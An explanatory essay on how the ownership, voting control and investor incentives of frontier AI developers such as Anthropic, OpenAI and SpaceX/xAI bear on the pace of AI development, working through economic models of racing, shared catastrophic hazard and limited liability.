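# How ownership and investor incentives shape the pace of AI development

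## Who owns the companies building advanced AI

A small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train AI models at or near the strongest level available. They are usually called frontier developers. Training costs so much that the younger companies have had to sell large stakes to outsiders, and OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals now belong to a mix of founders, employees, investment funds, a charity, government funds and bigger technology companies. This raises the questions of whether the owners gain when the companies develop AI faster, and whether they gain from keeping the companies private, meaning that the general public cannot freely buy shares. The answers matter to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe, because an owner who profits from speed has a reason to resist slowing down.

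In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised $122 billion. Amazon agreed to supply $50 billion of it, but $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (a loosely defined point at which AI can do most of what people can do), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Amazon may be paying for faster development and a stock-market listing, or it may just want to hold back the larger sum until it can sell its shares or the technology has arrived. Deciding which is more likely requires some knowledge of what an owner of such a company actually holds.

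### Shares, profits and votes

A share in a company usually carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the money from selling it. Control rights are the power to appoint directors or decide what the company does. In a simple company each share carries one vote, so an investor has the same percentage of the votes as of the profits. But a company can also issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes, and then those percentages can differ.

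Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10, with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder therefore has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, but only 10% of the cash-flow rights. If a buyer offered $1 billion for the company, the founder would receive $100 million and the investors $900 million, but the founder alone would decide whether to accept. If pausing development for a month reduced the company's value by $50 million, the founder would lose $5 million and the investors $45 million, but the founder alone would again decide whether to pause.

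Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a more extreme version of this. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, whose members are seven of the company's co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven's economic stake comes from the roughly 1.67 billion ordinary shares they kept after the company went public, which were worth about $163 billion at the first day's closing price, or some 9% of Anthropic's $1.8 trillion market value. Selling these shares would not weaken the Class F vote, because the prospectus makes it independent of the founders' economic stake, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through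 Founder LLC* reports.

Most of the money comes from people without that kind of power. A young company has little to pledge against a loan, so it sells new shares, often to venture capital funds. These funds collect money from pension schemes, universities and rich families, buy into young companies and try to sell the shares years later at a higher price. Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, two well-known examples, both own part of OpenAI. Each sale of new shares shrinks the percentage that earlier holders own, which investors call dilution. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the fall, but OpenAI took in a lot of new money over the same months.

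The fund's gain exists only on paper until it can sell. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange ("private" here does not rule out state ownership), and they get a price only when the company raises money or allows a sale. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had put $54.6 billion into OpenAI by the end of September 2026 and valued its stake at $99.6 billion. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* notes that this value was still based on a March figure. By contrast, anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and their price changes throughout the trading day. A company usually becomes listed through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. According to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, closed its first day of trading, 19 November 2026,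 at $97.17, and then fell about 5% after hours.

### Three things people call pace

Strictly, pace is how fast a developer makes its models more capable. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI now helps with the work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

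Release dates don't always reflect how fast a company's AI is advancing. A developer can finish a model and hold it back for months while its own engineers use it to build the next one, so outsiders would see a slowdown where none had happened. A company can also release small updates every few weeks while its best model barely improves. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised at the Nasdaq opening bell to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", the commitment on training mattered most, because a promise about deployment alone would not have limited capability growth.

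Spending is the easiest of the three to measure and probably the most misleading. OpenAI has said it is committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on physical infrastructure in the coming years. But data centres take years to build, and they use much of their capacity to answer customers' requests instead of training new models. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, which Mascarenhas and colleagues attribute mainly to $5 billion of computing costs under short-term commitments and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. These figures don't show how much of the computing went into making the next model stronger.

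According to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*, OpenAI's business plan is that more computing produces better models, better models make better products, and the revenue from those products pays for more computing. If this holds, an owner who wants revenue also wants models to become more capable. But some owners earn money from the computing itself. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. It did not disclose how much came from cloud services and how much from its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft earns cloud revenue whenever OpenAI uses more computing, whether or not that produces a better model.

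### The main developers in December 2026

The percentages below come from company filings and statements, or from press reports of them. "Unconfirmed" means there is no reliable current figure for a stake or share of votes.

| Developer | Legal form | Private or listed | Largest holders | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Listed, November 2026 | Amazon about 14.7%; Alphabet about 13.7% | Seven founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most of the board |
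| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Private | Microsoft 24%; SoftBank about 13%; OpenAI Foundation 26% in October 2025, now unconfirmed | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | For-profit corporation | Listed, June 2026 | Elon Musk, percentage unconfirmed | Musk, percentage unconfirmed |
| Alphabet (owns Google DeepMind) | For-profit corporation | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin; large fund managers; percentages unconfirmed | Page and Brin, through shares with ten votes each |
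| Meta | For-profit corporation | Listed | Founder Mark Zuckerberg; large fund managers; percentages unconfirmed | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| Microsoft | For-profit corporation | Listed | Large fund managers, percentages unconfirmed | No controlling holder; a single class of common stock |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | Private | Founder Liang Wenfeng and associated entities, percentage unconfirmed | Liang, percentage unconfirmed |
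| Moonshot | For-profit company | Private | Founders, Alibaba and other investors, percentages unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | For-profit company | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Widely spread, percentages unconfirmed | A partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors |
| Zhipu | For-profit company | Listed in Hong Kong | Founders and investment funds, percentages unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
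| MiniMax | For-profit company | Listed in Hong Kong | Founder Yan Junjie, Alibaba and other investors, percentages unconfirmed | Yan, through shares with extra votes, percentage unconfirmed |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the interests of shareholders. This form is the exception in the table. At most of the American companies, founders or a body set up to guard the company's mission control the votes, while other people supplied most of the money. Microsoft is the clear counter-example. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists about 7.4 billion shares in a single class of common stock, so an investor's influence depends on how much they own. This difference matters for any claim that investors' desire for profit sets the pace of AI. A large enough group of Microsoft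 shareholders could in principle elect directors who would speed things up or slow them down, but a similar group at Meta or Alphabet would be outvoted.

The founders' 50.1% in Anthropic's row does not give them control of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and removes a majority of the directors, while the founders' votes decide the remaining seats and shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The two largest outside holders have less say than their stakes suggest. Amazon owns 1.92 billion Class N shares, which carry a claim on profits but no ordinary vote, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The percentages for Amazon and Alphabet assume a price in the middle of the range that Anthropic first advertised. The final price was higher, so the true figures may differ a little.

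OpenAI separates ownership from control in another way. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which the company grew, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, based on figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but its current percentage is unconfirmed. If new investors diluted it as much as they diluted Microsoft, it would now hold about 23%. It may hold less, because in early 2026 it was considering selling some shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). The same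 report said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no shares in the company, so a rising share price is not an obvious reason for him to want OpenAI to move fast.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. In September, Sam Altman postponed the listing until after 2026, saying the company wanted to prioritize safety work, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). The delay leaves OpenAI the largest American AI developer that is still privately held.

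SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $86.25 billion when it listed in June, and the offering concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Its shareholders own xAI, the developer of the Grok models, along with rocket and satellite internet businesses. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba also combine AI development with other businesses. Alphabet's shareholders own the Gemini models and a search and advertising business that AI could help or hurt, so they do not have the simple interest in faster AI that an Anthropic shareholder might have. Alphabet is also one of Anthropic's largest owners, and Herald Business reports a count of more than 30 investors with stakes in all three of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

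The Chinese developers have more conventional legal forms than Anthropic or OpenAI, but they are less transparent. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, listed DeepSeek and Zhipu simply as for-profit companies, while describing the American trusts and nonprofits at length. Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong, which requires them to publish accounts and name their large shareholders. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such obligation. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded, and the fund financed it for its first years. A developer with a single wealthy backer does not need to impress venture investors every few months, whatever other pressures it faces.

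State-owned investors also hold stakes. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek joined OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. These stakes do not give them control, because the founders and the trust hold the decisive votes at Anthropic and the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

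## Why an owner gains by arriving first

Suppose an investor owns 2% of a frontier developer and has no meaningful vote. Whether that investor wants faster AI development depends mostly on how speed affects the value of the shares. The usual argument that speed raises their value has three premises.

Money is worth more the sooner it arrives. An owner who discounts future money by 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, loses about $500 million in today's terms for each month that a $200 billion payoff is delayed. The discount rate alone gives only a mild reason to hurry.

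Arriving before rivals is worth more to an owner than just arriving sooner, because the developer with the strongest model may win customers who then stay with it. A month's lead could bring in far more than the interest gained by receiving revenue a month earlier. The size of this gain is hard to know, because customers can also switch when a competitor releases a better model.

A developer that hurries bears only part of the risk it adds. If its haste makes a catastrophe more likely, for example because people lose control of an AI system, its rivals and the public bear much of the loss.

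An owner can believe the danger is real and still prefer to go faster. The formal version of this argument goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which an unsafe winner can destroy all the value of the technology, but firms are still tempted to cut safety to improve their chance of winning.

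### What a month of delay must buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the three premises into one formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The formula gives the hurdle, which is how much safety a month of delay must add before a developer will accept the delay.

In the model, N developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each developer keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize.

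Gan describes the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. A hazard of 1% a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, so a V of 1% is a reduction of 0.01.

Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, a year of delay cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower developer spends more months running models that are already dangerous. At the baseline racing speed, the extra safety knowledge from one month of delay removes about 10.8% and the extra exposure adds back about 2.6%, leaving V at a little over 8%. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, V would be negative and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

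Now take one developer in an even race and let it arrive a month sooner.

Gan splits the industry's danger evenly among the N developers, so when one developer hurries, the industry's cumulative hazard rises by V/N and that developer loses the same fraction of its own expected value. Every rival also loses that fraction of its value, but the hurrying developer ignores those losses. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

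Its gain from the calendar is r, the monthly discount rate.

A developer's gain from the contest depends on two more quantities. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how strongly the market rewards a head start. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize, against any one rival, by e^k, which is a proportional rise of about k when k is small. In an even race among N developers, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and arriving a month sooner raises that chance by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). The prize share, s, is the prize divided by the industry's total value, which is the prize plus the value of the N businesses that the developers keep whether or not they win. Multiplying the increase in the chance of winning by the prize, then dividing by the developer's expected value, gives a proportional gain of k(N − 1)s/N.

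The developer stops speeding up when cost and gain are equal:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)s/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

**V = Nr + k(N − 1)s**

A developer accepts another month of delay only if V is at least as large as the right-hand side. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every developer, the right-hand side is just r. The developers then arrive together, so none of them gains a lead, and one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. The calculation under this rule also includes all of the hazard.

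Gan's baseline has three developers, r = 0.25%, k = 0.075 a month and s = 0.5. Discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, adds 0.50 points, and the contest adds 7.5 points (0.075 × 2 × 0.5). The total is about 8.3% a month, roughly 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Suppose each of the three developers has a business worth $100 billion and the prize is worth $300 billion, which makes s one half. Each developer then expects to be worth $200 billion. Arriving a month sooner earns one of them about $0.5 billion from the earlier date and raises its chance of the prize by 1.7 percentage points, worth $5 billion. If V is exactly at the hurdle, the extra hazard costs it $5.5 billion, so it breaks even. Each rival loses $5.5 billion from the same hazard and another $2.5 billion from its worse chance of the prize. The three together are $16 billion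 poorer, but an owner of only the developer that hurried loses nothing and would have no reason to object.

Gan's externality covers only the harm that developers do to one another, and the common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff. Neither hurdle includes losses to the public, and a rule that included them would probably slow development further.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In the baseline, V rises as developers spend more of their computing on research, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. Gan's results for different arrangements are below. Every developer spends 5% of its computing on safety, and whatever remains after research goes to serving customers.

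| Arrangement | Computing spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
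| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The research share under the common rule looks implausibly small, and the 69 months depend on a doubtful assumption. Gan assumes that each developer's computing doubles every six months however slowly the developer goes, so a slow developer has far more of it in the later stages. Over 69 months it grows to almost 3,000 times the starting amount. It isn't clear who would pay for this at companies that had almost stopped improving their models. The row with a 12-month limit describes a more plausible case, but there the risk falls only to 47%.

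Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. An owner who persuades a single company to slow down therefore gives up much of its chance at the prize for only part of the safety benefit.

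Spending more on safety doesn't solve the problem either, because developers offset some of the benefit by moving faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers put all their remaining computing into research. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the reward for getting ahead would stay the same.

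In Gan's calculations, how much of the danger comes from the contest, and how much from losses that developers ignore, depends on which is removed first. The abstract reports that removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule. In the table, making the prize independent of speed cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points in that gap. If each developer instead first counts all the hazard from its own research while the contest continues, the hurdle drops to 2.75% and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

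The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety from a month of delay to offset any gain from speed, including its gain from the contest. Gan's average over the two orders, 65%, is a fairer summary than the 90%.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate of the real danger of AI. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses that 40% to set how productive safety research is. The discount rate and the prize share are assumptions.

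The contest sensitivity, which represents how much customers reward a head start, makes up most of the hurdle but has the weakest support. Gan inferred it rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on research, calculated that V at that pace is about 8.3%, and found that discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%. Gan attributed the remaining 7.5% to the contest, so that figure would also include any other motives for racing, such as founders' desire to be first or a company's fear of running out of money.

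The fitted k implies that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time in an even race. This is plausible for a market where a lead helps but doesn't guarantee a win. Other values of k would be plausible too, and the results are sensitive to the choice. If k were half as large, developers would use 8% of their computing for research and the risk would be 49%, compared with 95% and 81% if k were twice as large.

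For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of k leads developers to spend half their computing on research. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a developer avoids a lot of exposure by moving through them quickly, and beyond a certain speed V starts to fall. A developer whose rivals spend 50% would then do better by spending either almost nothing on research or as much as it can. The 13-month limit is awkward because the median forecasts Gan cites for the same period run from 9 to 18 months. If k stays at its baseline value, the model again produces a race, and a more extreme one, in which developers spend 95% on research when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

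The fit also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than training stronger ones.

It fails for a different reason when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, V at the assumed racing pace is only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that already comes from discounting and the hazard externality. Developers would go faster than the assumed pace even if they gained nothing by arriving first. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%, so if those medians are taken at face value, no contest is needed to explain the race. Gan replies that the risk conditional on a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the researchers' general figures, which seems right, but nobody knows by how much.

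At an intermediate risk of 25%, the hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest accounts for 44% of that gap, averaged over the two orders of decomposition, so the hazard externality matters more. The contest looks most important when AI is most dangerous, because only a very strong reward can then explain why anyone would run the risk.

### More rivals, more speed?

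In Gan's formula, every added developer raises the hurdle. The term Nr grows because each developer takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. The contest term grows because the effect of having one more rival to take the prize from outweighs the fall in s as more businesses share the industry's value. With the prize fixed at three times the value of one business, the hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

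This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the contest term peaks at three developers and then shrinks, and each may slow down a little as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Each firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms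 still race even though success has a negative expected value.

In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the AI race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." An owner in that position would be better off if the whole industry stopped, but worse off if only their own company did.

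Such an owner might sincerely ask for regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may back common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Statements of support don't show which explanation is right, since a leading company would be expected to make them in either case.

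The same study suggests that giving firms more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra money can pay for safety as well as speed. A cap on computing or funding could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, which roughly describes the American one.

Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and one of them has published results on both sides. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which nobody's survival is safe. The danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and whether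 that level can last depends only on the most reckless player. If this model fits AI better, cautious owners at one developer would change little while a rival had reckless ones. For the argument about owners, the total number of firms matters less than the step from one firm to two, where the models agree that the danger starts.

They disagree more about how rivals respond when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the business that each developer keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. With three developers, the dividing line is a prize worth three times that business. The model's baseline uses exactly that value, so a small act of restraint there produces no response from rivals.

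### When rivals slow down without a rule

Gan's developers each pick one research share and keep it, so they never react to one another during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, models two firms that do react to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap between capability and threshold never lowers the risk.

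A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. If two firms moving together at the speed of safety, g, both raced instead, each would go faster by 1 − g, and its profit would grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is lower than this, racing pays better than permanent restraint, and the two firms cannot sustain a safe pace.

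If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore slows down only if the hazard is greater than that. Above this second cutoff, only pacing is stable. Between the two cutoffs, universal racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

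In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If the rival will pause in return, a leader who pauses does well, and both settle into a safe pace. If the rival races throughout, a leader who slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

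This weakens any general claim that owners want speed. Between the cutoffs, the same owner, with the same shares and the same view of the danger, would want the company to race if its rival was racing and to slow down if its rival was cautious.

Impatience makes racing more likely. The worst risks of a race come late, when capability is far ahead of safety, and an owner who discounts the future heavily gives them little weight. This agrees with Gan's formula, where a higher discount rate r raises the hurdle directly. But if the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, patience does not affect Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, because the danger is as great at the start of the race as later.

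Secrecy also encourages racing, because rivals may not know how strong a developer's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race unnoticed for the whole lag, and by the time its rival responds it has a lasting lead. For a range of moderate hazards, the understanding holds only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh had already found a related effect in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. If rivals learn of the stop late, the technology goes further and the risk of ruin rises. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

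Gan considers the extreme case of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance the whole industry. The hurdle would fall to r, as it does under a common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign developers would read it too. An owner who had paid for a lead would have little reason to agree to publish.

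Fudenberg and Koh's optimism depends on danger acting as a deterrent, so that a higher hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger may not deter at all. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a dangerous AI, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing. If the first deployment goes wrong, both suffer the same catastrophe. Each player bears the same loss whether it goes first or waits, so the loss cancels out of the decision. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

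The disagreement is over whether one firm can make the world safer by waiting. Tan's player waits while a rival deploys anyway, so in Gan's terms the player's month of delay adds no safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses slows the frontier itself, and its rival may then slow down too. Tan's assumption seems more accurate when developers are nearly level, and Fudenberg and Koh's when one is well ahead and the others can see what it is doing. The assumption that second place is worth almost nothing also looks too strong for the commercial market, where several developers have large businesses.

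### One firm, one decision-maker

These models each treat a competitor as a single decision-maker with a single payoff. Fudenberg and Koh's firms maximise profit, and Gan's developer maximises its own expected value. None of the models includes shareholders who want different things, or a founder whose share of the votes exceeds their ownership stake. Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race, and income that does not depend on who wins the prize, such as Microsoft's cloud revenue from OpenAI.

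Each term in the hurdle depends on who the owners are. A fund that must sell in three years may have a different discount rate r from a founder who never plans to sell. The formula also assumes that whoever decides on speed bears the developer's whole loss. Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes but about 9% of the company's value, so if a month of delay cost the company $1 billion, they would bear only about $90 million of it. An investor with shares in two rivals gains less when one takes the prize from the other, and an investor whose return is capped may gain nothing from a larger prize. Gan's 8.3% hurdle applies to a developer with a single owner who keeps it to the end and owns no part of its competitors, and none of the leading American developers has such an owner.

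## How an owner's losses and time horizon change the gain

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company owes more than it owns, its creditors and the people it has injured usually cannot claim the difference from the shareholders. This matters for the pace of AI development because a serious accident might do far more damage than any developer could pay for.

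Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, wrote that limited liability shifts risk to other people without removing it. They asked why nobody builds a large company with a tiny investment and borrows the rest. They argued that lenders would not put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would be drawn to ventures that would almost certainly fail but pay enormously if they worked. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money.

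Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one returns $120 million, which leaves the owners $20 million after they repay the debt. The risky one returns either $200 million or $40 million, with equal chances. Its average return is also $120 million, but the owners get $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so their average rises to $50 million. The lenders' average falls from $100 million to $70 million. Economists call it risk-shifting when owners choose the risky project at the lenders' expense.

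In Jensen and Meckling's account, lenders who expect the owner to switch to the risky project protect themselves by paying less for the company's bonds, so the owner ends up bearing the cost. People whom an AI system might hurt have no contract with its developer and cannot charge it for that risk in advance. Courts can make the developer pay afterwards, but they can only collect what it has.

### A 1% chance of a very large accident

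For example, a developer with no debt might have shares worth 100 units. Going faster would add 10 units to its value and bring a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 units of harm to other people. After an accident, the company would pay out all 110 units and go bankrupt.

The owners have a 99% chance of holding shares worth 110, or 108.9 on average, so they expect to gain 8.9 by going faster. Everyone else has a 1% chance of losing 4,890 after compensation, an expected loss of 48.9. Together, the owners and the public are 40 worse off on average. If the owners had to pay for all the harm, they would expect to gain 10 and lose 50, so they would refuse to go faster.

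In this example, the owners gain from speed as long as the chance of an accident is below about 9%, but the owners and the public together gain only if it is below 0.2%. Once the harm exceeds what the company can afford, its size makes no difference to the owners, who lose their 110 whether the harm is 5,000 or 5 million. For smaller accidents, limited liability changes nothing, because the owners pay in full through the fall in the value of their shares.

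The hurdle of 8.3% a month already includes this protection, because in Gan's model a developer loses only its own value in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe cost owners L times the value of their shares, each bit of added hazard would cost them L times as much, and the hurdle would fall to 8.3% divided by L. With L at 50, a month of delay would only need to cut the cumulative hazard by 0.17 percentage points. That is lower than the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule, because developers under that rule still count only their own losses.

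### What companies did when their liability shrank

Owners seem to take less care when the law caps their losses. The best evidence comes from industrial pollution in the United States, where a company that owns another company has limited liability, just as a person would. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court ruling on who pays to clean up toxic sites when the subsidiary that polluted them is insolvent. Some regional courts had held a parent company responsible if it was able to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant.

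The ruling gave new protection to parents in some regions, while parents elsewhere already had it. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups, which belonged to 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic pollution on land than the others. These plants cut back on pollution-reducing changes to the production process by 15 to 17%, while their production and employment did not noticeably rise.

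The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries. This fits the theory, since a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. Investors also seem to have understood the protection's value, because shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the court's hearing.

This evidence bears more on how carefully companies develop AI than on how fast, because the protected plants did not increase production. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be a smaller safety budget at the same pace of development. The effect was modest compared with the gap between 0.25% and 8.3% in Gan's model, although a toxic site is a much smaller danger than the one Gan considers.

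The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure, with toxic emissions 39% higher for each extra layer of corporate hierarchy. This is a correlation, and companies may put their dirtiest plants behind more layers for the protection. Research on lenders and owners is more divided. Akey and Appel list several studies in which companies shifted risk as Jensen and Meckling predicted, and about as many in which they did not.

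### When the owner would die too

Limited liability protects an owner's savings, but it can't protect the owner from a catastrophe that kills people everywhere. Removing it would do little to discourage developers from risking such a catastrophe. A developer that expects either complete success or extinction has no reason to fear a larger legal penalty, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

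Tan proposes collecting the penalty in advance. A developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying a powerful system, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In Tan's model of two rivals, a player would be as careful as society would want if the deposit were twice the loss that each player would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much against global ruin, but a smaller sum would still discourage some deployments, and the scheme could work well for survivable disasters.

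The deposit may not need to be so large. In Tan's equation, it is forfeited only if the system fails, but under the rule Tan describes in words, it is forfeited for any uncertified deployment. Under that rule, the deposit would have to equal twice the loss multiplied by the chance of failure. If that chance were 1%, the deposit would be a hundredth of Tan's figure.

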